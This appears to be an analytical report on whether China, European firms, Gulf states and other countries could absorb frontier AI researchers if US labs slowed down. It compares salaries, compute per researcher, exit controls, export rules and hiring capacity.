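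Former colleagues may be a better way to reach senior people. Tian had worked with Vinces Yao before following him to Tencent, according to *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯* (郑, 2026). He started working on models that combine vision and language in July 2026. By September he was running Hunyuan's multimodal work and reporting to Yao, according to TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026). If a slowdown led a few respected researchers to move to China, they could recruit former teammates, so departures might grow faster than the first months suggested.

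The state also has programmes to attract researchers. The national government started its Thousand Talents Plan in 2008, and cities have competing schemes such as Shanghai's Pujiang programme and Shenzhen's Peacock Plan, according to Kwan's *The Wave of Chinese Researchers Returning Home under the Trump Administration*. Shanghai's Pudong district offers top young scientists up to about $14.7 million in project funding. Another Shanghai district pays living allowances of up to nearly $300,000 and gives startups free or cheap offices. Universities can use a national fund for excellent young scientists from overseas.

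These programmes probably matter more to professors and founders than to someone joining Tencent, which can fund its own hires. They can also create legal trouble in the US. Under the China Initiative, which began in 2018, US prosecutors pursued researchers who hadn't disclosed Chinese funding or connections, and nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese descent. The Biden administration ended the initiative, but a researcher might still hesitate to apply for a Chinese grant before leaving a US job.

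Most offers are more modest than Yao's. A postdoctoral researcher in Singapore told Liu that before he graduated, leading Chinese technology companies offered him technical management jobs paying 2 to 3 million yuan a year ($280,000 to $420,000). Universities had offered him associate professorships with the right to supervise students and build a team.

### Chips, hours and families

Compute is the clearest professional reason to stay in California. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that the top US labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, even counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. ChinaTalk warns that Chinese labs could soon lose access to those chips.

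Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Qwen, said in January 2026 that OpenAI could devote a massive amount of computing to next-generation models, while at Alibaba "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources", according to NDTV's *Alibaba Group's AI Head, Who Warned Of US-China Tech Gap, Steps Down*. He thought US computing capacity was probably ten to 100 times China's, as ZDNet Korea's *알리바바 AI '큐원' 프로젝트 리더 하차…AI 경쟁 속 리더 공백 우려* reports, though he also said scarcity had encouraged his team to design more efficient methods.

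The chip shortage affects leaders less than their teams. Yao can influence which Tencent projects get chips, while some researchers at OpenAI couldn't get enough to test their ideas. A mid-level researcher who joined a Chinese lab would probably have less compute than at a US lab and no more say over how it is allocated.

The effect of a slowdown on this comparison would depend on how deep it was. If the US labs' compute for frontier work fell by half, they would still have about eight times as much as the Chinese labs. It would have to fall by nearly 94% before the two were equal. But during a complete halt, even a Chinese lab with few chips would offer more frontier training work than any leading US lab.

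Chinese technology companies are also known for "996", a schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week. American labs can be demanding too, but Mint reports that US companies generally offer better work-life balance.

Many people stay in the US because of their families. A teenager who has grown up in California can't easily switch to a Chinese state school, although Kwan notes that China now has many more international schools. Some people return to China for family reasons. One pharmaceutical researcher told Mint that he went home to be closer to his ageing parents.

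People have political reasons to leave both countries. In a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States in late 2021 and early 2022, 72% said they didn't feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving. Thinking about leaving doesn't mean going, and only ten of the 100 researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed moved to China in six years. The survey also covered scientists in general, many of whom depend on government grants, unlike staff at OpenAI or Google.

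### Getting out again

Researchers who move to China can be less sure of being able to leave than those who move to London, who usually can, because the Chinese government increasingly treats AI experts as a national asset. Since early 2025 the authorities have advised leading AI experts not to travel to the United States, citing national security and the risk of leaks, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Liu cites. Mint's *China could yet trump the US in a global scramble for AI* mentions reports that the authorities have also restricted travel by some DeepSeek employees.

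The case of Manus, which makes AI agents, went further. The company started in China but moved to Singapore in July 2025 and closed its Chinese operations. An American venture capital firm's investment had brought scrutiny from Washington, and Anthropic had stopped serving Chinese users, which threatened Manus's access to the Claude models it relied on. Late that year, reports emerged that Meta was considering buying Manus. The Chinese authorities then investigated the deal and reportedly barred Manus's chief executive and chief scientist from leaving China. According to Liu, regulators believed the company had harmed the national interest by taking 40 core technical staff and their data abroad.

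Other companies responded to the Manus case. MiroMind, an AI company backed by the Chinese entrepreneur Chen Tianqiao, had arranged for some of its Chinese researchers to work in Japan and Singapore, where they could use more computing power. After regulators warned MiroMind in March 2026, Chen separated the Chinese business from the global one, banned code sharing between them and cut back staff travel.

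China's exit law lets the authorities cite national security to stop citizens from leaving, and the government introduced new entry-exit rules in 2026. Returnees with US passports can also be stopped, since the law allows exit bans on foreigners in some circumstances, such as when they have an unresolved court case.

Dai Mingjie, a policy researcher at South China University of Technology, told Liu that the Chinese controls are limited and defensive. Damien Ma of Carnegie China thinks incentives keep talent better than restrictions do. Tian joined Tencent after the Manus case became public, so the restrictions haven't stopped everyone from returning, but nobody has measured how many people they have deterred.

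Returning to the US could also be difficult. A green-card holder who stays abroad for more than a year without a re-entry permit can lose permanent residence, and a former H-1B holder would need an employer to sponsor them again. A researcher who expected US labs to restart within a year would therefore risk a lot for a few months of frontier work. That risk would matter less if the slowdown looked likely to last five years.

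### Do Chinese labs need returnees?

DeepSeek relies heavily on people who have only studied and worked in China. Its seven main papers list 356 authors, and the Hoover Institution found career records for 271 of them. Of those, 145, or 53.5%, had never had an affiliation outside China. The share among all 356 could be higher or lower, since the other 85 had no usable record.

Returnees may be more important at the centre of the company. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten are known to have spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Up to 21 may have studied or worked abroad, though some may just lack records. The 80 authors who once had a US affiliation were the most accomplished group in the study, with an average of 4,108 citations. They may have written their most cited papers after going home, so the average doesn't show how much they learned in America.

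One returnee, Yao, seems to have changed a lot at Tencent. He threw out much of Hunyuan's training data because it was poor, stopped chasing public leaderboard rankings and had his teams design the model together with Tencent's consumer app. Four months after his appointment, Tencent released a rebuilt model. Tencent says that in its own tests, the finished version, released in the summer, makes about half as many common-sense errors as the first. Yao also had plenty of help. Roughly 30 engineers moved to Tencent from ByteDance's Seed unit in about a year, according to ChinaTechNews. The three headhunters in the Financial Times report moved about as many people from the United States to China for all their clients combined.

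Hiring a star from abroad can also upset the people already there. KrASIA's *Alibaba hires DeepMind researcher for Qwen* reports that Zhou took over post-training at Alibaba from Yu Bowen. Yu left at around the same time as Lin, who later founded a company in Shanghai. Lin gave no reason for leaving. Willison (2026) suggested in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen* that Lin resigned because Alibaba had put someone from Google's Gemini team in charge of Qwen, but hadn't confirmed this.

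In September Alibaba gave the top Qwen job to Dayiheng Liu, one of its senior researchers, according to The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*. Two months later it denied a rumour that Zhou had left and said it would sue the publisher responsible (TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026)). If Willison is right, Alibaba gained one experienced researcher and lost at least one of the people who had built its best models.

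A US slowdown could make returnees more valuable to Chinese labs. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese labs couldn't learn from US advances. With fewer new American models to study, a Chinese lab would have more reason to hire someone who had worked on unreleased ones.

### A dozen companies

The number of employers limits how many researchers could continue pretraining work in China. A partner at the recruitment firm Bosi Talent said in late 2026 that only about a dozen Chinese companies could still sustain heavy spending on pretraining, because others had given up building their own foundation models. This is one recruiter's estimate, and companies' willingness to spend could change if excellent researchers suddenly became available.

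The limit matters most for the senior jobs that attracted Wu and Yao. If each of the dozen companies had five senior research posts, there would be only about 60, and most would already be filled. Posts do open up, as when Pang Tianyu, who had joined Tencent from a Singapore lab as a chief research scientist, resigned within nine months. But if a few hundred people left US labs for China, most would have to join someone else's team.

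Ordinary jobs would be easier to find. ByteDance's Seed unit lost nearly 70 specialists in a year and presumably needed to replace many of them. Moonshot and DeepSeek, which might appeal more to frontier researchers, have had far fewer departures. Companies have raised their standards and now mainly want graduates of top universities who went straight into leading labs and finished whole projects under commercial pressure. Many researchers at OpenAI or Google DeepMind would qualify, but a recent recruit who had worked on only one part of a training run might not.

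### Researchers who aren't Chinese

This recruitment seems to work far less well on people without ties to China. All the prominent hires from US labs described here earned their first degrees in China. In Carnegie's NeurIPS 2025 sample, at most about 60 US-origin authors worked in China.

The Straits Times reports that China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers despite two years of offering them large grants and a visa for scientists. The K visa removes some paperwork, but a foreigner would still have to live, and often work, in Chinese, and would face the same chip shortage. An Indian or French researcher who loses frontier work in San Francisco has no family or career reason to accept those conditions unless a Chinese company offers far more than other foreign employers.

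Naturalised Americans who grew up in China fall between the two groups. They speak the language and often have family there, but they would return as foreigners unless they gave up their US citizenship.

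## Could European employers take them in?

A French or Indian researcher with no ties to China would probably rather work in Paris or London than in China. European employers could take in such researchers only if they had funded research posts, enough compute for each researcher, and the money to sustain both for several years. Even a company with a billion dollars and 50 researchers may be unable to afford another hundred.

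### Five companies

The companies in the table have their headquarters in Europe and don't belong to a US lab, though American investors own shares in most of them.

| Company | Staff | Money raised | Compute | Main research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Paris | 1,000 (May 2026) | About $7.4bn, including loans | 13,800 Nvidia chips for its first data centre | Large language models |
| AMI Labs, Paris | About 12 researchers (March 2026) | $1.03bn | – | World models |
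| Ineffable Intelligence, London | – | $1.1bn | Rented from Google Cloud | Reinforcement learning |
| Recursive Superintelligence, London | – | $650m in the first half of 2026 | – | AI that improves AI |
| Black Forest Labs, Freiburg | About 50 (late 2025) | $300m in its latest known round | – | Image models |

Mistral said at its first conference that it had 1,000 employees, according to VentureBeat (2026). It had 15 in 2023. TrueUp, a site that tracks hiring at technology companies, puts the current number at 700. Many of these employees work with customers such as Airbus and BMW, so Mistral has far fewer than 700 frontier researchers. In September it raised another €3 billion, which it describes in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* as the largest equity round ever by a European technology company.

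A month later Mistral previewed Large 4, a language model trained for two months on about 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, the training would have taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the limit in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Mistral AI publie les poids ouverts de son modèle « Large 4 »* (2026), three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, from 28% to 41%, just above the score of the Chinese model GLM-5.3. Mistral is the only one of the five that mainly builds large language models, so it would best suit a pretraining researcher from OpenAI or Anthropic.

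Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, founded the Paris startup AMI Labs after 12 years at Meta. He considers language models a "dead end", and AMI instead builds world models, which learn to predict how a physical scene will change. In March it planned to grow to 50 researchers within six months, according to IO+'s *Europe’s $1B AI bet* (2026). Its chief executive, operating chief and head of world models all used to work at Meta. But AMI is also hiring in New York, Montreal and Singapore (Observer's *Yann LeCun’s Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026)), so a researcher could join it without leaving the United States.

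David Silver's Ineffable aims to build systems that learn by trial and error rather than from human writing. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that by September the company had hired six senior people it calls cofounders, four of them from Google DeepMind.

Recursive Superintelligence, which Tech.eu counts as a British company, is trying to automate AI research. Its founder, Tim Rocktäschel, also came from DeepMind, according to StartupCafe's *Cea mai mare finanțare seed primită de un startup european* (2026). If US rules restricted using models to build their successors, Recursive would be an obvious place to continue that work, so it may matter more to the relocation objection than its size suggests.

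### Chips and salaries

Mistral doesn't publish how many of its staff do frontier research. If one in five does, its 13,800 chips give it about 69 per researcher, before setting any aside for customers. Hiring another 300 researchers would cut that to about 28 unless Mistral bought more chips. It plans to expand from a 40-megawatt training site to 200 megawatts of capacity by 2027 and a gigawatt by 2030.

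Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told the Financial Times that its September funding would give the company about as much compute as Chinese labs have, according to ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*. If so, a researcher leaving a US lab would lose about as much compute by moving to Mistral as by moving to a Chinese lab.

Smaller labs can offer more chips per person, as long as they employ few researchers. In the pay example, a Paris employer needed about $2.1 million a year to match a San Francisco package. If AMI paid 50 researchers that much for four years, it would spend $420 million and have about $610 million left. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that would rent about 7,000 H100s around the clock over those four years, or 140 per researcher. Paying 150 researchers the same amount over the same period would cost $1.26 billion, more than AMI has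 raised.

If AMI paid each person $500,000 in cash and the rest in shares, it could afford the larger team and still rent about 56 chips per researcher. So the number of researchers it could hire depends heavily on whether people who have been earning stock in Anthropic or Google would accept shares they can't yet sell.

### A year of hiring

Mistral grew 156% in 12 months, according to TrueUp. It grew faster when it had only a few dozen employees, but a company of 1,000 could hardly repeat that. The table uses the 156% rate for Mistral and the planned pace of 38 new researchers in six months for AMI. Ineffable, Recursive and Black Forest Labs don't publish enough to calculate a growth rate, so their rows are guesses.

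| Company | Assumption | Hires in a year | Frontier researchers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 156% growth; one hire in five does frontier research | 1,560 | 310 |
| AMI Labs | Its planned pace continues for a full year | 76 | 76 |
| Ineffable | Same pace as AMI | 76 | 76 |
| Recursive | AMI's pace, scaled to its funding | 48 | 48 |
| Black Forest Labs | Doubles in size | 50 | 50 |
| Total | | About 1,800 | About 560 |

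Anthropic alone has 5,300 employees, about three times the total number of hires. But if a leading US lab has at least 300 frontier researchers, as in the earlier guess, the five European companies could on paper hire all of one lab's researchers in a year, though not the 1,500 or more at all five US labs.

The true number would probably be much lower, because European graduates and people from other companies would compete for the same posts. If people from US labs took a quarter to a third of the posts, roughly 140 to 190 researchers would find places. Mistral also had far fewer vacancies than this growth would require. TrueUp listed 174 openings of every kind in mid-2026, before the latest funding round, and a fifth of those would be about 35.

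Paying 560 researchers would also be difficult. At $2.1 million each, they would cost $1.2 billion a year, or $4.7 billion over four years. That is nearly half of the roughly $10.5 billion in the funding table, much of which the companies have already spent or need for chips. The estimate of 560 is an upper limit on how fast the companies could hire, and they might not be able to keep everyone.

### Public money

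European governments have tried to attract American scientists since 2025, but mostly those at universities. The EU's Choose Europe programme set aside €500 million for all fields of science from 2025 to 2027. Through the European Research Council, an established scientist can apply for up to €2.5 million over five years, plus up to €2 million for moving to Europe. Spending the full €4.5 million on chips would keep about 48 H100s running and leave nothing to pay a team.

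Applications for the council's senior grants from scientists based in the United States rose from 23 to 114 in the 2025 round. That shows interest, but applying doesn't commit anyone to moving. Aix-Marseille University, which ran one of the first schemes for American scientists, received about 300 applications in 2025 and welcomed its first eight recruits that summer. More recently, the Paris Brain Institute's *Artificial intelligence and data science* announced that 96 people had applied to lead junior AI teams there and that the institute had chosen two. Both will study how the brain works, starting in 2027.

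There is no public record of a frontier lab researcher moving to Europe through any of these schemes. This isn't surprising, since the schemes offer academic pay and mainly help people whose grants are at risk.

Britain's sovereign AI programme is more relevant because it also invests in companies. Its fund backed Ineffable, which then hired the four researchers from DeepMind. But they may well have been living in London, in which case Britain only kept researchers it already had.

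European universities can do serious training work if they get enough public compute. In 2025, ETH Zurich and EPFL, the two Swiss federal institutes of technology, released Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They used a national supercomputer to train it on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run needed about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, below the limit in the US bill. But ETH Zurich and Oxford have dropped out of the top ranks of employers in Carnegie's NeurIPS study, according to Stan.

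The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) would suit displaced lab researchers better. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched it on 2 December 2026 as a non-profit laboratory for research that is too expensive for a university team and too far from a product for most investors. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, and the governments are considering contributing 100 million chip-hours a year (Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*).

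That much computing equals about 11,400 chips running all year, or 114 each for 100 researchers. But the states haven't said which machines they would offer, and scattered chips are of little use for one large training run. The €800 million also includes donated computing and engineering help. Even if it were all cash, it would pay for fewer than 90 researchers at $2.1 million a year each, though it could support several hundred at university salaries. EFAI still has to choose its director and recruit its first researchers.

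### What makes growth difficult

European companies have much less capital than the US labs. By June 2026, Mistral had raised about $4 billion in total, while Anthropic had raised $161 billion and OpenAI $186 billion, according to PitchBook figures in ServerNews' *Mistral привлёк €3 млрд с оценкой рыночной стоимости более €21 млрд*. OpenAI had raised $122 billion earlier in the year, about 35 times as much as Mistral raised in its record round in September.

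Investors from outside Europe led or co-led large rounds besides Ineffable's. Samsung led Mistral's, and Jeff Bezos's investment company co-led AMI's. If a slowdown meant such investors could no longer profit from faster progress at US labs, they might put more money into Paris companies, or they might invest less because they expected AI companies everywhere to face limits soon.

Tax can make shares less attractive to employees. Britain's main tax break for startup options is open only to companies with gross assets of up to £120 million, so a lab that has just raised $1.1 billion can't use it. France's scheme for young companies is more generous and taxes the gain when employees sell. American staff usually owe tax when their RSUs vest, but at a listed company they can sell some shares to pay it. Mensch said in November that Mistral was preparing to list its shares, probably in Europe,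 but not this year, according to Boursorama's *"Un projet personnel de Macron" ?* (2026).

Much of the promised compute will also arrive late. In 2025, the European Commission announced plans for up to five AI gigafactories, data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. It planned to invite bids that year but postponed the call to 2026. A researcher who left San Francisco in early 2027 couldn't count on using one of these data centres. Mistral will still be developing its site in Borlänge, Sweden, during 2027.

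European regulation is probably a smaller obstacle than its reputation suggests. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as in the US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The US bill would forbid such training for the time being, while the EU allows it if companies notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. These duties also apply to US labs that sell models in Europe, so researchers at those labs can't avoid them by staying in California. If Congress passed the bill, training a model like Large 4 would still be legal in France but not in the United States.

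### Would they come?

European employers have had more success hiring US companies' staff in Europe than attracting researchers from the United States. By January 2024, less than a year after its founding, Mistral had recruited more than half of the team behind Meta's LLaMA model, according to Contrary Research, but Meta had done much of its early Llama work in Paris. Silver and Rocktäschel teach at University College London, so they too could leave a US company without changing cities.

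AMI comes closer to showing that a European lab can attract people from America. LeCun moved to the United States in the 1980s, and he chose Paris for his company partly because he thinks Silicon Valley is fixated on generative models. CzechCrunch's *Tři měsíce, tři miliardy dolarů* relays a report that AMI was hiring from DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, but doesn't say how many joined or where they had lived. Some Europeans in California surely want to go home. Interface found that more AI professionals now move from the United States to Europe than the other way, although few of them are frontier researchers.

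Research outside language models attracts people who share LeCun's or Silver's views, but it could appeal less to someone who has spent five years on pretraining and would need to learn a new subject. A researcher interested in world models might not need to leave the United States, since a limit on the largest training runs would still allow smaller experiments there. Investors are also eager to back such work. Dina (2026), in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*, reports on another team that left DeepMind to build world models.

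Mensch said in October that Mistral was only a few months from catching up with the American giants (Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026)). He has an obvious interest in saying so. Mistral admits that Large 4 trails the most advanced systems in areas such as programming (StartupCafe's *Startup-ul francez Mistral lansează un nou model de inteligenţă artificială*). Boursorama's *IA : Mistral tente de revenir dans la course avec son nouveau modèle* (2026) describes all the most advanced AI as American or Chinese.

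Still, Mensch's claim would matter more if the US labs stopped. If Mistral were a year behind and the US labs halted frontier training for two years, Mistral could catch up and offer the most advanced language-model work outside China. Like Moonshot, it could do this without thousands of people. Its research team may number around 200, so even 100 experienced researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic could make a large difference.

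European employers could take them in only if their governments allowed the work to continue, and those governments would be far more likely than China to join a US-led slowdown. Limits that applied to American chips abroad would also bind European companies. Mistral trains on Nvidia chips. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reports that Ineffable rents next-generation Nvidia chips from Google Cloud.

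## Could the Gulf, Singapore, South Korea or Canada take them in?

Abu Dhabi and Riyadh could pay for researchers more easily than Mistral or AMI can, but they depend even more on American chips. Canada, South Korea and Singapore can get chips more easily but have less money for each researcher.

### Who trains models in the Gulf

The best-documented employer is Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. Its Institute of Foundation Models released six open models called K2-Horizon in September (Reuters, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, 2026). The largest has 375 billion parameters but uses about 23 billion for each token.

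The institute's technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), compares this model with four other open models released around the same time and places it first or second on most coding and agent tests. The model did worse on expert-level science. The institute ran the comparison itself and didn't include Moonshot's Kimi K3.

The run that used the most computation was for a smaller model that uses all 32 billion of its parameters on every token. At six operations per parameter per token, it took about 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations, a little under half the limit in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Falcon 180B, which Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) released in 2023, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴, so the largest known training runs by Gulf institutions have hardly grown in three years. Mistral's Large 4 took more than four times as many operations as either model.

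| Employer | Main models | Known research staff | Known compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models | K2 family | At least 68 core contributors to K2-Horizon | Nvidia H200s, number not public |
| TII, Abu Dhabi | Falcon family | – | Rented up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s from Amazon for Falcon 180B |
| G42, Abu Dhabi | Jais, a family of Arabic models made with MBZUAI and the US chipmaker Cerebras | – | US approval in 2025 for the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s |
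| HUMAIN, Riyadh | ALLaM, an Arabic model | – | The same approval as G42 |
| King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), Saudi Arabia | Mostly academic research | – | About 2,800 Nvidia GH200s in its Shaheen III supercomputer |

Only 13 of K2-Horizon's core contributors are listed under pretraining engineering. A dozen experienced people from OpenAI or Anthropic would almost double that group and could probably have a lot of influence over what it built.

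None of the well-known researchers who left the five leading US labs has gone to the Gulf, though. The region's prominent recruits have mostly been academics. MBZUAI's president, Eric Xing, came from Carnegie Mellon, and KAUST hired Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, from Switzerland in 2021. People have also left. Julien Launay, Baptiste Pannier and Daniel Hesslow, who had helped build Falcon, founded the startup Adaptive ML in Paris in 2023.

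### Gulf jobs in California and Paris

A researcher can work for MBZUAI without moving to Abu Dhabi. When the university launched its Institute of Foundation Models, it opened a lab in Sunnyvale, California (MBZUAI, 2025), and the institute also has a lab in Paris. The institute calls Abu Dhabi its headquarters and the other two sites research hubs, but doesn't publish how many people work at each. Mikhail Yurochkin, who led the data work on K2-Horizon, used to work at IBM's research lab in Massachusetts.

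The Sunnyvale lab would be a convenient first stop for someone leaving a slowed US lab, since they wouldn't have to move house. But a US law restricting training would apply there too, so continuing a banned project would mean moving to Paris or Abu Dhabi.

G42 also has links to researchers it doesn't employ. It signed memoranda of understanding with Yann LeCun's AMI Labs in October, according to TradeArabia's *G42 and Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs sign MoUs* (2026). Such agreements could let the Gulf benefit somewhat from the Paris team's work, though a memorandum usually commits neither side to much.

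### Washington's control over the chips

In January, MBZUAI, G42 and Cerebras released a reasoning model called K2 Think V2. WAM's *Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence launches second edition* (2026) describes it as "fully sovereign". The data and methods may be MBZUAI's own, but it trained the underlying model on Nvidia chips.

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a US rule that took effect on 10 July, sets the terms for buying more chips. Advanced chips still need a licence to enter the UAE unless the recipient is a government agency or an approved company. The approved companies are G42, its cloud business Core42, and eight American firms, which include Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI but not Anthropic.

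The rule doesn't name MBZUAI or TII either. Its exemption for government agencies leaves out state-owned corporations and the agencies' contractors and grantees. A university lab would therefore probably need a licence or separate approval to get its own new cluster, though it could rent computing from G42 instead.

G42's own status expires on 6 April 2027 unless it becomes a US company or gets fresh approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nobody outside the government seems to know what becoming a US company would involve. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such a condition. It could mean registering in a US state, selling a majority stake, or putting only the sensitive parts of the business under American control. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become mostly American-owned, according to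 Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the present status instead of restructuring the company.

If G42 became a US company, a law slowing American developers and their subsidiaries could cover it, and researchers who had moved to Abu Dhabi to avoid the law might still be working for a company bound by it. If G42 stayed Emirati, the bureau could make a limit on training runs a condition of renewal. It could also act quickly, because US export law exempts these rules from the usual public comment period. The July rule took effect four days before it was formally published.

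Tighter terms would block new shipments more easily than they would stop the use of chips already in Abu Dhabi, and G42 may have many chips there by the time a slowdown begins. At 40% of their top speed, 35,000 GB300s could finish a training run at the US bill's compute limit in three or four days.

The UAE has some leverage of its own. It has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake own shares in G42. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Those investments might also make Abu Dhabi hesitate to recruit aggressively, since doing so would weaken companies it partly owns.

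Saudi Arabia's access to chips is less secure. HUMAIN buys them under a licence that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user, and Park told EnterpriseAM that it "may be ephemeral" (*A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls*, 2026).

American politics could change the terms for both countries. Before the midterms, Democrats said they would investigate whether a $500 million Emirati investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company had influenced the chip approvals. They have since won both chambers of Congress. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, interviewed before the vote, thought a complete reversal was unlikely because American cloud companies had already committed so much to the region.

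### The war with Iran

The UAE fought alongside the United States against Iran in 2026, and its data centres became targets. Strikes in March damaged two of Amazon's data-centre zones in the country. EnterpriseAM reports that Amazon said in September it couldn't restore data that customers had kept in only one of its zones. Iran's Revolutionary Guard also said it had hit an Amazon data centre in Bahrain.

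Construction has continued in the Middle East, which has roughly 1 gigawatt of data-centre capacity and another 2.2 gigawatts being built. A large training run is more vulnerable to a strike than an ordinary website, because it needs thousands of chips working together in one place. The institute saves K2-Horizon's progress about every 250 steps and copies finished checkpoints to Amazon's storage service. A strike would therefore be unlikely to erase a whole run, but the team would need another big cluster to continue it.

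There are no good public figures on how the war has affected hiring. Israel is a rough comparison. About 8,300 of its technology workers, around 2% of the total, left for a year or more between October 2023 and July 2024. Most stayed, but they already had homes and relatives there. A family in San Francisco choosing between Abu Dhabi and London has much less reason to accept the risk.

### Singapore between the United States and China

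Singapore suits teams that include both Chinese and Western researchers. People work in English, many also speak Mandarin, and a Chinese citizen can fly home for a weekend. ByteDance's TikTok has a headquarters there, Alibaba runs a joint institute with Nanyang Technological University, and Google DeepMind and Microsoft have set up research teams.

Employers in Singapore do little frontier training. The National University of Singapore hosts AI Singapore, a government-funded programme that built its recent language models by adapting open models from abroad, including Alibaba's Qwen. The main public cluster for AI has 320 Nvidia H100s. In 2024 the government set aside up to S$500 million for advanced chips, which could buy many more.

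Singapore's most relevant recent arrivals, Manus and some of MiroMind's researchers, came from China. Beijing's response to both companies has made Singapore a riskier place for a Chinese team to continue its work.

Washington has applied pressure too. American officials have asked whether Chinese companies obtained restricted chips through Singapore, and in 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained them. According to the Federal Register, the licence requirement for advanced chips also applies to any company whose parent is in China, wherever its office is. So a Chinese lab can hire researchers in Singapore, but it can't freely buy the best American chips for them. It would have to rent the chips, and Washington could restrict that as well.

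In a slowdown, Singapore would probably be most useful to a Chinese-born researcher who wanted to be closer to family without living under China's exit controls.

### South Korea, Canada, Japan and Israel

South Korea has several companies that train large language models from scratch, including LG, SK Telecom, Naver and the startup Upstage. In late 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply the country with more than 260,000 chips over several years, about 50,000 of them for government projects. LG AI Research, which makes the EXAONE models, may be the strongest research employer. Honglak Lee, formerly of Google Brain, became its chief scientist in 2020 and has helped it recruit in Michigan, so LG too can hire people without asking them to move. In 2024 South Korea still lost slightly more AI workers than it gained. Its labs would probably appeal mostly to Koreans, and the US labs have far fewer Korean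 researchers than Chinese ones.

Canada would be the easiest move for most people in California. Cohere, a Toronto company that trains language models for businesses, raised about $600 million in 2025. It also hired Joelle Pineau, who had led Meta's fundamental AI research, although she already lived in Montreal. David Duvenaud returned to the University of Toronto after leading a team at Anthropic, but he had only been on leave. The government has committed C$2 billion to computing, including up to C$240 million for Cohere. It has also committed C$1.7 billion to recruiting researchers in all fields and hopes to attract more than 1,000.

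David Ha and Llion Jones, both formerly at Google, co-founded Sakana AI, Japan's best-known AI startup. Jones also co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer. Both already lived in Tokyo when they started the company. Sakana has worked on automating scientific research and on combining existing models, which takes less computing than pretraining. If US rules restricted automated AI research, Sakana could attract researchers for the same reason Recursive in London could. Japan's public AI supercomputer, ABCI 3.0, has 6,128 Nvidia H200s.

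Israel has many AI engineers, a large Nvidia workforce and the language-model company AI21 Labs. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence has an office in Tel Aviv, but it is an American company, so US limits could apply there too. A national supercomputer with about 4,000 Nvidia B200s opened in 2025.

Companies from these four countries and Singapore can currently buy American chips without a licence, but the US government could reverse this. The export regulations already require a licence worldwide for the most advanced chips. The bureau enforces that requirement only for certain countries and for companies with parent companies in China and a few other places. In a slowdown, it could begin enforcing the requirement in Canada or South Korea without writing a new one.

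### How many each place could employ

The ranking is based on estimates of how many frontier researchers from abroad each place could employ on frontier work by the end of 2028, if American chips kept arriving. The estimates assume about 70 chips per researcher, close to the earlier guess for Mistral, and exclude the US labs' own offices. The team sizes and most of the hiring rates are guesses, so the numbers could easily be wrong by half.

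| Rank | Place | Researchers | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UAE | 300 | G42's 35,000 chips would support 500 people, and existing teams fill perhaps 200 of those posts |
| 2 | Canada | 150 | Cohere may have 100 frontier researchers and could double that; universities and institutes might add 50 |
| 3 | South Korea | 100 | Four companies with perhaps 100 each could double, but people already in Korea would take about three-quarters of the new posts |
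| 4 | Saudi Arabia | 80 | HUMAIN's chips would support 500, but with few experienced leaders it might absorb only 40 a year |
| 5 | Japan | 60 | Half of ABCI 3.0 would support about 45, and Sakana might add 15 |
| 6 | Singapore | 50 | The public cluster supports only about five; most posts would be at companies that rent chips |
| 7 | Israel | 40 | The national supercomputer would support about 57, but startups already use part of it |

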